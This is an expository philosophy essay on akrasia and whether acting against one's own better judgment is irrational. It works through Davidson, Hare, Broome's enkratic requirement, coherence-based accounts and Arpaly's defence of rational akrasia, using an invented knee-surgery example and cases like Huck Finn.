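# Is It Irrational to Act Against Your Own Rational Analysis? Judging Reasoning, Acts and Persons

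## The question and the things that can be called rational

Philosophers use the word akrasia for freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. English writers usually call it weakness of will. Since Plato, philosophers have argued about whether anyone ever acts this way and whether people who do are irrational.

Nora, an invented patient, has torn cartilage in her knee and must choose between surgery and physiotherapy. She reads the leaflet her doctor gave her, thinks about the weeks off work, the risk of infection and the odds that exercise alone will be enough, and concludes that physiotherapy is the better option, all things considered. Then she rings the clinic and books the surgery. Nobody pressed her into it, and she learned nothing new between the conclusion and the call. If a friend had asked her while she was on hold, she would have said that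 physiotherapy was better.

Whether that is irrational depends partly on what the word describes. It might describe Nora's analysis, meaning her conclusion about which option is best and the reasoning that led her there. Philosophers call such a conclusion her "better judgment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) notes that this means a judgment about which option is better overall, not a superior judgment. It can be careless or wrong. The word might instead describe the booking, which can be assessed separately from her analysis. If Nora had tossed a coin, one could still ask whether surgery was a sensible thing to book for someone with her knee and her information.

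The booking probably reflects a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way. Perhaps Nora grabs whatever will end the waiting, or does what she thinks surgeons expect of her. A tendency operates across many situations, so one phone call is poor evidence of whether it is a good one. Nora herself can also be called rational or irrational, and she may have run her affairs sensibly for forty years. Philosophers have written less about the rationality of persons than about the rationality of acts. Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, observe that contemporary writers have generally concentrated on individual actions, even though "weakness of will" sounds like a flaw of character.

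The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made a similar separation for excuses in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). He wrote that we can take apart "the machinery of the act" and excuse the planning, the decision and the execution separately. He thought many disputes about which excuse fits arise because people do not say what they are excusing. Disputes about irrationality often arise in the same way, because people do not say what they are calling irrational.

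Judging the analysis and the act separately gives four possible combinations. In the table, "sound" means that Nora responded properly to the evidence she had, so a sound analysis can still reach a false conclusion.

| | Nora follows her analysis | Nora acts against her analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound analysis** | Little dispute, unless a bad result can make a choice irrational | Most philosophers find the act irrational; they disagree about why, how badly, and what it says about Nora |
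| **Unsound analysis** | Disputed: the act fits her conclusion, but her evidence may not support it | Most disputed: the act clashes with her conclusion, but her evidence may support it |

The bottom row has "may" because an unsound analysis can reach the right option by luck. Suppose Nora misread a figure in the leaflet, but her evidence favoured physiotherapy anyway. Booking surgery would then go against both her conclusion and her evidence, and would be hard to defend. The case is harder to judge if her evidence favoured surgery all along.

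### Three readings of one sentence

"A rational analysis can yield an irrational act" can be read in more than one way. The plainest reading describes Nora as first introduced, when she reasons well and then does the opposite of what she concluded. "Yield" is a loose word here, since she makes the booking in spite of her analysis.

But an analysis can also be about what sort of person to become. Suppose Nora works out that she loses months to second thoughts, and that over the years she would do better as someone who accepts the first appointment a clinic offers. She trains herself into the habit. One day the habit leads her to accept an operation she can see is the worse option. Her analysis did lead to this act, by way of the disposition she trained, and philosophers disagree about whether such an act is irrational when the habit behind it was worth having.

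Nora may also have reasoned competently and acted on her reasoning, only to find her knee worse after six months of exercises. Anyone who calls her choice irrational for that reason is judging it by its result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) retells a case of John Broome's that makes judging this way look doubtful. Lois has a piece of fish in front of her and doesn't know that it contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois does not seem irrational if she eats it.

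What counts as the result of an act can depend on how one describes the act. Austin discussed an asylum attendant named Finney, tried for manslaughter in 1874 after he turned the wrong tap and scalded a patient to death. One can describe Finney's act as turning on the hot tap, with the scalding as its result, or as scalding the patient. Likewise, "she did something reasonable and it went wrong" and "she did something that wrecked her knee" could be two descriptions of the same choice.

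An example of one reading of the question is not evidence for another, so the example of Lois's fish doesn't show whether people can knowingly choose what they think is worse.

### What akrasia is and what it is not

Donald Davidson, whose 1970 paper shaped most of the later debate, defined akratic action by three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weakness of will. The agent does *b* intentionally, she believes that an alternative, *a*, is open to her, and she judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better than *b*. Nora meets all three. The words "all things considered" exclude many ordinary choices. A man who takes chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, is not akratic if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall.

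Akrasia differs from changing one's mind because the person must still hold the judgment when she acts. If, as the phone rang, Nora came to think surgery was better, and thought so until she hung up, she was at worst fickle. This makes akrasia hard to detect. The psychologist George Ainslie has argued that preferences shift sharply as a reward gets close. Perhaps judgments shift with them, so that a person who seems to have acted against her judgment held it only before and afterwards.

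Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, answers with the example of a divorce lawyer who tells a famous client's secrets at a party. The lawyer has long understood why she must not do this, has resisted the temptation many times, and regrets it as soon as she has done it. If she had changed her mind, she would have dropped a stable and well-grounded judgment for reasons she could recognise as bad, and then taken it up again, both times without new information. Tenenbaum thinks this would be no less irrational than akrasia, and a more complicated explanation.

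That seems right for the lawyer, but the argument depends on her judgment having been stable and well grounded. Tenenbaum accepts that akrasia is harder to attribute where a judgment was not. So when people supposedly do well by acting against an unsound analysis, it is also hardest to be sure that they still believed the analysis.

Akrasia requires a free act, so compulsion does not count. If Nora dreaded waiting so much that she could not have put the phone down, she acted against her judgment but was not akratic. As the philosopher Gary Watson pointed out, one mark of compulsion is that the agent acts merely to get rid of a desire, whereas people normally act to satisfy one. The border between akrasia and compulsion is not sharp. Some theories explain akrasia by desires far stronger than the agent thinks they deserve to be, and critics reply that someone driven by such a desire, perhaps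 horrified at what she is doing, begins to look compelled.

Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), also separates akrasia from weakness of will. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to hold out against desires one expects to have later, and weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those desires. He imagines a man who is convinced by every argument that he should give up meat, but goes on eating it and says without embarrassment that he never intended to stop. The man is akratic, but Holton would not call him weak-willed. If he had repeatedly vowed to stop and broken each vow, he would be both.

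Nora never made a resolution, so on Holton's account she is not weak-willed either. If she had resolved to do physiotherapy, and then one painful night talked herself into believing that surgery was best, she would be weak-willed without being akratic. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, also points out that a person can be strong-willed in acting against her own best judgment.

The word "unreasonable" keeps Holton's account from condemning every broken resolution. Someone curious about thirst might resolve to drink no water for two days, and be suffering badly after one. Holton thinks the failing would be to carry on. Tenenbaum objects that revising a resolution is not irrational in itself, and gives the case of a man with anorexic tendencies who has sworn off dessert and then decides, correctly, that he should enjoy himself more. Holton could presumably agree, since the man's revision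 is reasonable. Tenenbaum's other point is harder to answer. When giving in does look irrational, it is often because the person had judged that he should not trust his own deliberation in front of the dessert tray, and then trusted it. He has still acted against his better judgment, in this case a judgment about when to deliberate. Holton had also claimed to be describing ordinary speech, but Stroud and Svirsky report that he later grew less sure. Nora's case does not depend on who is right about the phrase, because Holton agrees that people act against their best judgment and is content to call it akrasia.

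### Whether akrasia is possible at all

Socrates and the twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare both denied that Nora's case can happen as described. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates examines the common explanation that people who know what is best are "overcome" by pleasure. He argues that being overcome can only mean taking a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good, and that whoever does this has mismeasured the two, so the fault is ignorance. Hare argued from the function of evaluative words. "I ought to do *a*" guides conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" Hare held that this answer must be a command to oneself, "Let me do *a*", rather than a description of the facts. Assenting to the "ought" therefore involves assenting to the command, and sincerely assenting to a command addressed to oneself means carrying it out, if the time to act is now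 and one is able. Anyone who fails to do *a* either was unable to, as Hare thought of Medea in the grip of her passions, or did not really judge that she ought to. In the latter case she may be using "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people would say she ought to do.

If this is correct, the right-hand column of the table is empty, and Nora either could not help herself or did not believe what she said about physiotherapy.

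Austin replies, in a footnote aimed at Plato and Aristotle that doesn't mention Hare, that "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." His example is a dinner at an Oxford college where the pudding is an ice-cream bombe with one segment for each person at the table. Austin, who is very partial to ice cream, takes two. He does not lose control of himself, or snatch at the dish and wolf the pieces down while his colleagues look on in dismay.

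Austin's footnote is a strong argument against the idea that everyone who gives in to temptation was unable to resist. It is weaker against the inverted-commas explanation, since Austin says only that he is "even conceivably" going against his principles, and a defender of Hare could insist that he did not really hold them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weakness of will finds it highly doubtful that lip service explains all the remaining cases, but this appeals to common experience more than it refutes the explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare had softened his view by 1992, allowing that different things go wrong in different cases and that the true explanation may sometimes involve something like Plato's division of the soul.

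Anyone who rejects Hare's argument and allows for akrasia has to explain why it is puzzling. Hare remarked that nobody is puzzled when a person thinks one stone is the roundest nearby and picks up another. If judging an option best were no more closely tied to action than judging a stone the roundest, Nora's booking would be no more puzzling than that, but most people do find it puzzling.

### Coherence and reasons

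Someone who calls Nora irrational could mean either of two failings. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's own beliefs, intentions and judgments, which "fit together right", as Way (2022) puts it in a review of *Fitting Things Together*. A woman who intends to buy groceries today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, and does not intend to get on her bike is structurally irrational, even if she already has plenty of food. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons or evidence one has, whatever one thinks of them. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse race may have perfectly coherent attitudes, but he is substantively irrational because he has strong reasons not to make the bet.

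Assessing the two charges requires different information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but each can see that he should not hold both. Similarly, a stranger who knows nothing about knees can see that Nora's judgment in favour of physiotherapy clashes with her intention to have surgery. But the stranger would need to see the leaflet and the scan to say whether surgery was a reasonable choice.

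Philosophers disagree about how the two are related, and even about whether both should be called rationality. Broome uses the word only for coherence, and Lois's fish is part of his argument. He holds that whether a person is rational cannot depend on facts outside her mind, although what reasons she has can. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it concerns only the reasons her evidence makes available to her, so Lois may be rational in eating the fish. Benjamin Kiesewetter explains incoherence in terms of reasons. On his view, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when at least one of them must be unsupported by reasons, whatever the person's situation. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons? Which Rationality?*, defend a deep distinction between the two kinds. Few philosophers who study belief now accept that coherence is enough, and the orthodox view among them is that a person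 who fails to respond to her evidence is to that extent irrational.

These positions disagree about the difficult version of Nora's story, in which she misread the leaflet and her evidence favoured surgery. Booking surgery then fits her evidence but conflicts with her conclusion in favour of physiotherapy. Broome faults her for that conflict. Kiesewetter can agree that something has gone wrong but place the fault in her judgment about physiotherapy rather than in the booking. Fogal and Worsnip's view allows two verdicts, one on her coherence and one on her response to the evidence. Whether and how to combine them is a further question.

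## The view that acting against your own analysis is always irrational

On Davidson's view, Nora's booking is irrational because it goes against her own conclusion, however well or badly she read the leaflet. Many later philosophers agree, and some treat akrasia as the clearest example of practical irrationality. They disagree about what exactly is wrong with it and whether the fault lies in the booking or only in the mismatch between the booking and her judgment.

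### Davidson's account

Davidson first had to show that akrasia, which he called incontinence, is possible at all. Two principles that he found very plausible seem to rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weakness of will discusses them under his labels, and they run roughly as follows:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks she is free to do either, then she will do *a* if she intentionally does one of them.
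- **P2.** If someone judges *a* better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Let *a* be physiotherapy and *b* surgery. Nora judges physiotherapy better, so by P2 she wants it more, and by P1 she will choose it if she chooses either. But she booked surgery. Hare would say that she either never really judged physiotherapy better or could not help choosing surgery. Davidson was "absolutely certain" that incontinent actions exist. He wanted to keep both principles while accepting that Nora really made the judgment.

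His solution depends on the logical form of the judgment. Nora starts with what Davidson called prima facie judgments, such as "in light of the risk of infection, physiotherapy is better" and "in light of the months of exercises, surgery is better". She can accept both without contradiction or commitment to an overall verdict. She then combines more considerations until she judges that "in light of everything I think relevant, physiotherapy is better". This all-things-considered judgment still only relates an option to a body of considerations. An all-out judgment is simply that physiotherapy is better, without reference to any considerations. P2 is about all-out judgments, but Davidson defined incontinence in terms of all-things-considered ones. So Nora can judge physiotherapy better all things considered, never reach the all-out judgment, and book surgery without violating either principle.

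The encyclopedia entry compares Nora to Hercule Poirot, who may think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Poirot may reasonably want more evidence. Nora isn't waiting for anything, so she lacks his reason for not drawing a conclusion. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson also held that the incontinent agent makes an all-out judgment in favour of what she does. Nora would then think that surgery is better, full stop, and that physiotherapy is better in light of everything relevant. She does not contradict herself, because no all-out judgment follows logically from a relational one. But she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best in light of all the relevant reasons they have.

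Nora has a reason to book surgery, since it will end the waiting. But she has no reason to book it rather than choose physiotherapy, because she has already weighed the waiting and judged that it was not enough to favour surgery. Davidson wrote that such a person sees "something essentially surd" in her own behaviour, meaning something she cannot make sense of.

This is probably the best ground for the view that akrasia is always irrational, because it does not require the analysis to be correct. Suppose Nora misread the leaflet and surgery really was the better option. Somebody who had read it properly could defend the booking for that reason, but Nora couldn't, because she does not know about her mistake. If she began to suspect it, she would have a reason to reopen the question, and might soon drop her judgment. While she holds it, she has no defence of the booking that she could accept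 herself. Critics such as Nomy Arpaly reply that people can act rationally without being able to make sense of what they are doing.

Many philosophers who accept Davidson's verdict doubt his explanation of how akrasia is possible. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and drinking a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early tomorrow. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think that. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped at Poirot's stage. If he has made the all-out judgment, then P1 or P2 is false, and Davidson has explained only some cases of akrasia. But Sam is no more rational than Davidson's agent, and if anything he looks less rational, since he drew the conclusion and then ignored it.

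### Narrow and broad senses of "irrational"

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon writes that a person is irrational "in the clearest sense" when her attitudes do not match her own judgments. This happens when she keeps believing something she judges she has good reason to reject, or fails to form and act on an intention she judges she has overwhelmingly good reason to form. Someone who is merely careless or mistaken is open to rational criticism, but Scanlon does not call her irrational.

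Derek Parfit thought this sense of "irrational" too narrow. He held that the ordinary word also covers people who fail to respond to clear and strongly decisive reasons, whether or not they recognise them as reasons. Calling someone irrational in this broader sense is strong criticism, like calling them "foolish" or "crazy".

*Predictably Irrational?*, a philosophical chapter that sides with Scanlon, uses a puzzle to separate the broad sense of "irrational" from Scanlon's. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Suppose that a man will be shot if he gets it wrong, and he says ten cents without checking. In the broad sense he is irrational, since simple arithmetic gave him a decisive reason to answer differently. In Scanlon's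 sense he is foolish but not irrational, because he believes what he thinks he has good reason to believe. *Predictably Irrational?* criticizes the broad sense for lumping together different kinds of failing. That is a good reason for a theorist to prefer the narrow sense, but it does not settle what "irrational" means in ordinary use.

The two senses differ most clearly if Nora misreads the leaflet and then dutifully does her exercises. Scanlon would not call that irrational, but Parfit would if the leaflet was clear enough. When she acts against her judgment, she is irrational in Scanlon's sense almost by definition. The "almost" is needed because Scanlon mentions an overwhelmingly good reason, and Nora may have thought physiotherapy only slightly better. Scanlon's narrow sense makes the claim that akrasia is always irrational safer but less informative, because anyone who uses it still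 has to explain why a clash between judgment and action matters.

### Broome's enkratic requirement

In *Enkrasia*, Broome (2013) says that rationality requires you, roughly, to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. He calls this requirement Enkrasia, and it concerns intentions rather than acts. Coates, in *The Enkratic Requirement*, shows why with an example. Sara is tipsy and believes she should have only non-alcoholic drinks for the rest of the evening, but she decides to have another beer anyway and picks up an alcohol-free one by mistake. She has done what she thinks she should, yet she seems no more rational than if the beer had been alcoholic.

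Broome, in *Rationality*, gives a fuller version. Nora falls under the requirement at a given time if three things are true of her then:

1. She believes that she herself ought to have physiotherapy.
2. She believes that if she intended to have it, she would have it as a result.
3. She believes that if she did not intend to have it, she would not have it as a result.

If all three hold, rationality requires her to intend to have physiotherapy. Conditions 2 and 3 together mean that she thinks the matter is up to her. If she believed that a physiotherapist would treat her whatever she planned, she would not need the intention. The word "herself" limits the requirement to what Nora believes she ought to do. She may also believe that the clinic ought to answer the phone faster, but she need not intend anything about it.

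Philosophers disagree about how to read the "if" in this requirement. To compare the readings, we can set aside conditions 2 and 3 and write B for "she believes", O for "she ought", I for "she intends", R for "rationality requires" and F for the act in question.

- **Narrow scope:** BO(F) → R(I(F)). If she believes that she ought to F, then rationality requires her to intend to F.
- **Wide scope:** R(BO(F) → I(F)). Rationality requires of her that, if she believes that she ought to F, she intends to F.

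The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. Suppose she does not intend to do so. On the narrow reading, her belief makes the "if" part true, so rationality requires her to form the intention, and she can comply only by forming it. On the wide reading, the requirement applies to the whole conditional, which is false only when she has the belief and lacks the intention. She can therefore comply by forming the intention or by giving up the belief, and the conditional's logical form alone does not imply that she must form the intention.

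The wide reading lets Ava rethink her analysis, as she obviously should. It also lets Nora reread the leaflet, find her mistake, change her mind and keep the surgery appointment. So someone can hold that acting against your analysis is always irrational without holding that you must always follow it.

Narrow-scopers object that the wide rule is too easy to satisfy. It seems more rational to form an intention because of a judgment than to drop a judgment because one lacks the matching intention. Yet Nora could satisfy the wide rule by telling herself, as the receptionist looked for a date, that surgery must be best after all. The philosopher Alison McIntyre makes a related point. If akrasia is always irrational, people can escape a serious charge by changing their minds, which gives them an incentive to rationalise their lapses, though she thinks staying clear-headed about a lapse is typically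 better. Wide-scopers such as Broome reply that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on others. Nora's change of mind would then satisfy Enkrasia but could break one of those rules. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, thinks both sides are right, since moving from an incoherent state to a coherent one is always structurally rational, but in some cases how a person makes that move also matters.

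By Broome's own definitions, an akratic act need not be irrational. He calls an attitude irrational if the person would be more rational without it, and an act irrational if the attitude behind it is. Huck Finn violates Enkrasia because he believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but does not intend to. But if an intention to hand Jim over would have conflicted with many of Huck's deeply held moral beliefs, Huck may be more rational overall without it. It seems to follow that protecting Jim need not be irrational, even though Huck breaks a requirement of rationality. Coates similarly concludes that akrasia is always irrational but an akratic intention sometimes isn't. The claim that acting against your own analysis is always irrational is therefore easier to defend if it is about the combination of judgment and intention rather than the act.

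### From "I ought" to "I shall"

Broome argues that the belief and the intention are rationally linked because people can reason from one to the other, as Nora might have done while on hold: "I ought to have physiotherapy. So I shall." The second sentence expresses an intention, not a prediction. In *Précis* (2015), a summary of his book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, he describes reasoning as a mental process in which a person works on the contents of her attitudes by following a rule. The reasoning is correct when rationality permits basing one attitude on others in the way the rule describes. Broome thinks reasoning from the belief to the intention, which he calls enkratic reasoning, is correct in this sense. If he is right, Nora could have brought herself to intend physiotherapy by reasoning alone. He also argues more directly that akrasia is irrational and Enkrasia is the requirement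 not to be akratic, so Enkrasia is a requirement of rationality.

Critics deny that any genuine rule of reasoning leads from "I ought" to "I shall", a step known as enkratic reasoning. In reasoning about means, by contrast, someone who intends to visit Venice, and believes she will do so only if she buys a ticket, can reason that she will buy a ticket. Her thoughts form a valid argument if we ignore which are beliefs and which are intentions. Enkratic reasoning has no such pattern. "I ought to have physiotherapy" does not entail "I will have physiotherapy", because plenty of things that ought to happen do not.

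For this reason, Reisner (2013), in *Is the Enkratic Principle a Requirement of Rationality?*, concludes that strict consistency cannot justify the enkratic requirement. He suggests that a looser notion, which he calls unity, might do better. Someone who says "I ought to fear the tiger, but I don't" admits that she is not as she thinks she ought to be. But Reisner warns that a defect in someone's agency need not be a defect in her rationality.

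Coates objects instead to the idea that Nora should base her intention on her belief about what she ought to do. She ought to have physiotherapy for reasons such as the infection risk and the weeks off work. If she treats "I ought to" as a further reason, she counts those reasons twice. Coates thinks she should base both the belief and the intention on those reasons. If they are enough to convince her that she ought to have physiotherapy, but not enough to make her intend it, she is treating them inconsistently as reasons.

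Broome can reply that the correctness of reasoning depends on what we are permitted to do, not on logical validity, but his critics will then doubt that this reasoning is permitted. He also stresses that we are not required to do all the reasoning we are permitted to do. So even if Nora could correctly have reasoned her way to the intention, it would not follow that she was irrational for failing to. The direct argument avoids this problem, but it assumes that akrasia is irrational, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. Broome admits that Enkrasia is controversial. He says it does not feel quite like the rule against contradictory beliefs, perhaps because obeying it can take a difficult act of will.

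### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

Even if Enkrasia is a genuine requirement, we can ask whether we have any reason to satisfy it. Kiesewetter notes in *Review of Fitting Things Together* that philosophers who identify rationality with coherence still face the open question of whether we have any reason to be rational. Niko Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* (2005) is the best-known case for doubting that we do. Kolodny accepts that there are requirements of coherence, and even takes versions of the enkratic requirement to be the core ones, but he denies that they give us reasons.

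In the difficult version of Nora's story, her evidence favours surgery and she intends to have it, but she has misread a leaflet and believes that she ought to have physiotherapy. It is hard to see the point of changing her intention to match a misreading. If the narrow-scope requirement gave people reasons, Ava's belief would by itself give her a reason to exterminate humanity, a problem philosophers call bootstrapping. The wide-scope requirement avoids this problem, but one can still ask why having matching attitudes is good for its own sake. Kolodny argues that the pressure Nora feels comes from apparent reasons. Because she believes that she ought to have physiotherapy, it seems to her that she has strong reasons to have it, but someone who had read the leaflet correctly need not agree that she does.

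This would not show that Nora is rational. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, compares the requirements of rationality to the rules of Victorian etiquette, which required some things and not others whether or not anybody had good reason to comply. If rationality is like that, Nora has broken a rule, but calling her irrational is a much weaker criticism.

Broome believes that rationality gives us reasons, but says in the *Précis* that he cannot demonstrate it. Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have a more ambitious answer, which Fink (2023) sets out and then criticises in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*. On their view, if Nora has sufficient evidence that she ought to have physiotherapy, she has decisive reason to intend to have it. If she lacks that evidence, she has decisive reason not to believe that she ought to. So whenever she believes she ought to have it but doesn't intend to,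 she is ignoring a decisive reason, and they don't need to show that coherence is valuable in itself. The argument is attractive, but it gives little support to the view that akratic acts are always irrational. If she misread the leaflet, the reason she ignores is a reason to give up her belief, and the booking may be fine.

The argument also needs reasons for belief and reasons for action to agree. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, begins with Bernard, who has ordered a gin and tonic. His glass contains petrol, but it looks and smells like gin and tonic, so he rationally believes that he ought to drink it. The petrol is a decisive reason not to. If he does not intend to drink, his intentions fit that reason, yet he still seems irrational. Defenders reply, as they do about Lois's fish, that only the reasons a person possesses count.

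Safaei thinks the restriction is not enough, because responding to a reason takes a kind of practical know-how, which someone can have without being able to work out in theory what she ought to do. An experienced climber might be good at sensing bad rock, yet conclude from a competent reading of the guidebook that she ought to trust a particular hold. The reasons she possesses might permit her to believe that she ought to use it and also permit her not to intend to. Kiesewetter and Lord would then have to say that nothing is wrong with her, although she seems plainly akratic. They could reply that a climber with her skill does have evidence that the hold is bad, since her unease is presumably evidence of a sort.

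### What makes attitudes incoherent

Philosophers have tried to say what Nora's attitudes have in common with contradictory beliefs, even without settling whether we have reason to be coherent. According to Worsnip, attitudes are incoherent when, by their nature, anyone who holds them together is disposed to give up at least one of them under "full transparency". This means knowing consciously, without self-deception, that one has them all.

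Suppose you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you know you can only do it by calling her today, but you do not intend to call. This is easy to imagine if you don't consider these thoughts together. But if you said all of this out loud, it would sound like a joke, and your listener would conclude that you didn't really intend to tell her. Worsnip thinks we rely on this kind of coherence whenever we interpret people. If Tim wants a beer and walks to the fridge, we infer that he thinks there is beer in it. We do not need to assume that he is right, or that he ought to be drinking.

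Akrasia does not fit the test as well. A man who says that he ought to give away most of what he earns but isn't going to does not sound as though he is joking. Worsnip calls this a hard case and acknowledges a "widespread consensus that clear-eyed akrasia is possible". He could follow Hare and deny that the speaker really makes the judgment, or deny that akrasia is incoherent, but he finds both options too extreme. He proposes instead that incoherence comes in degrees. On this proposal, people are disposed to bring their judgments and intentions into line, but the disposition is weak enough that it can sometimes be blocked. Worsnip can therefore still claim that akrasia is always incoherent, but he has to treat it as less incoherent than failing to intend the means to one's ends. This conflicts somewhat with akrasia's reputation as the clearest example of practical irrationality.

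Fink takes the hard case as a sign that Worsnip has not found what makes attitudes irrational. He adds that the test wrongly counts someone as irrational if she wants to go skiing but has no belief about whether she wants to, because she would form the belief as soon as she became fully aware of the desire. Fink proposes that attitudes are irrational together when they cannot all succeed and this is transparent to the person who has them. On his account, a belief that one ought to do something succeeds only if one ought to do it. An intention succeeds only if one carries it out and it is not the case that one ought to do the opposite. Nora believes that she ought to have physiotherapy but intends to have surgery instead. Her belief succeeds only if she ought to have physiotherapy, but then her intention fails, so the two cannot both succeed.

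This account depends heavily on its second condition for intentions. In a plainer sense of success, Nora's belief could be true and her operation could go ahead as planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality similarly says that such accounts can count akrasia as irrational only by adding controversial success conditions.

Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, question an assumption behind much of this debate, that attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent. Random, unrelated attitudes do not conflict, but they are not coherent either. They propose an account of coherence based on support instead. A case from Coates may illustrate why this matters. Ryan believes that he should diet but is too lazy to intend to. Then his boss hints that he should try her regimen, and he starts it to please her, although he thinks he should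 resist being so obsequious. He now intends to do what he believes he should, so he satisfies Enkrasia. But he does not base this intention on his judgment or his reasons for it, just as he did not base his intentions on them when he was akratic.

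## The view that ignoring a mistaken analysis can be the more rational course

Suppose again that Nora misread the leaflet and that her evidence favoured surgery. Davidson would still call booking surgery irrational. Robert Audi and Alison McIntyre, in papers from 1990, and Nomy Arpaly, in one from 2000, doubted that a badly reached conclusion deserves so much authority. If Nora follows her conclusion, she will spend months on exercises that her evidence counts against.

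Audi held that acting against one's better judgment always counts somewhat against an act's rationality, but that the act can still be rational on balance if the judgment does not fit the agent's other beliefs and wants, and those beliefs and wants bring about the act. McIntyre argued that people can be better at responding to reasons than at recognising them, so an akratic agent may be doing what she has most reason to do without believing that she is. Arpaly went furthest and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that better judgments have "any privileged role".

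### Huck, Emily and Sam

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is running away from an abusive home and his friend Jim from slavery. Huck becomes convinced that he should turn Jim in because Jim is Miss Watson's property. He leaves Jim on their raft and paddles off in a canoe to do it, but when he meets two slave hunters, he finds that he can't. He tells them that the man on the raft is white, and stops them from checking with a lie about his father having smallpox. Afterwards he feels "bad and low", sure that he has done wrong.

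In Arpaly's example, Emily has always thought it best to do a PhD in chemistry. Over the years she grows restless and sad, and finds it harder to make herself work. Every so often she reconsiders, discounts these feelings and concludes she should carry on. One day she quits on impulse, still thinking she ought to stay. She might well call this irrational. A few years later, settled in another job, she can explain why she was unhappy.

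Sam, another of Arpaly's examples, is a college student who thinks he should become a hermit. To fill in the story, suppose he considered only how much he could read without interruptions, although he is sociable and has always been miserable alone. When the day comes to leave, he goes out to dinner with his friends instead.

| | What the analysis left out | What the act responded to |
|---|---|---|
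| **Huck** | His affection for Jim, and what he had seen of Jim as a person like himself | Those same impressions, which he had never deliberated about |
| **Emily** | Her talents lie elsewhere, and the students who thrive in the programme are very different from her | The same facts, by way of the unhappiness they caused |
| **Sam** (as filled in here) | His need for company, and how badly solitude has suited him | His fondness for his friends and his memories of being alone |

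### Arpaly's argument

Applied to Emily, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emily's better judgment is a belief about what she should do. In Arpaly's words, it is "just another belief".
2. Like any belief, it can be badly supported by the other things she believes and wants.
3. An act that conflicts with this one belief can fit the rest of her beliefs and desires better than obeying it would.
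4. When that is so, she is more rational in acting against her better judgment than she would be in following it.

Philosophy, et cetera's *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, where she says that following a best judgment can make someone "significantly irrational" when acting akratically would make her "only trivially so". Because Arpaly is only comparing the two courses, she doesn't have to say that Emily is fully rational. Emily would have done better still if she had worked out why she was unhappy, changed her mind and then resigned.

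A follower of Davidson could object to the first step. An all-things-considered judgment is supposed to sum up a person's other reasons, so treating it as one more belief to set beside them looks like counting the total on a bill as another item. But Emily left out the facts that mattered most, so her conclusion is a poor guide to what her beliefs and desires support taken together. The objection therefore gives her much less reason to respect her analysis than it would if the analysis were sound.

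Arpaly is also describing how an observer, or Nora herself a year later, should assess what Nora did, not giving advice. *It just dawned on me that* (2019), a blog post about Arpaly's paper, quotes her asking whether she advises people to act against their best judgments sometimes, and answering, "I do not." Nobody could follow such advice. If Nora decided on the phone that this was a time to ignore her analysis, she would now think it best to book surgery, so the booking would match her judgment.

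### Good reasons and good luck

A second hypothetical student, Dana, has the same talents and situation as Emily but quits because her horoscope recommends a change. Leaving is as good for her as for Emily, but it would be odd to praise her for a rational decision. Kauppinen, in *Rationality as the Rule of Reason*, borrows the philosopher Ernest Sosa's example of a ballerina who gets no credit for her dancing because her movements look graceful only as a result of stumbling about on a drug. A person likewise doesn't become rational just because misfiring neurons happen to give her the intention she needs.

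Arpaly's critics suspect that Emily is no better than Dana, because on the day Emily quit she could not have named a good reason for it. Arpaly replies that people often act for reasons without deliberating about them. A tennis player has no time to deliberate about a fast return, yet we call the shot brilliant. Arpaly also describes "dawning", in which someone changes her mind after long exposure to new evidence without ever deliberating about it. In another version of the story, Emily realises at the end of her third year that she should leave, although she never weighed the evidence that convinced her.

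These examples make it plausible that reasons can move us without our noticing, but neither is a case of akrasia. The tennis player has not concluded that she should leave the ball alone, and Emily's judgment changes when she realizes that she should go. So they don't show that someone can respond to reasons this way after deliberating and reaching the opposite conclusion.

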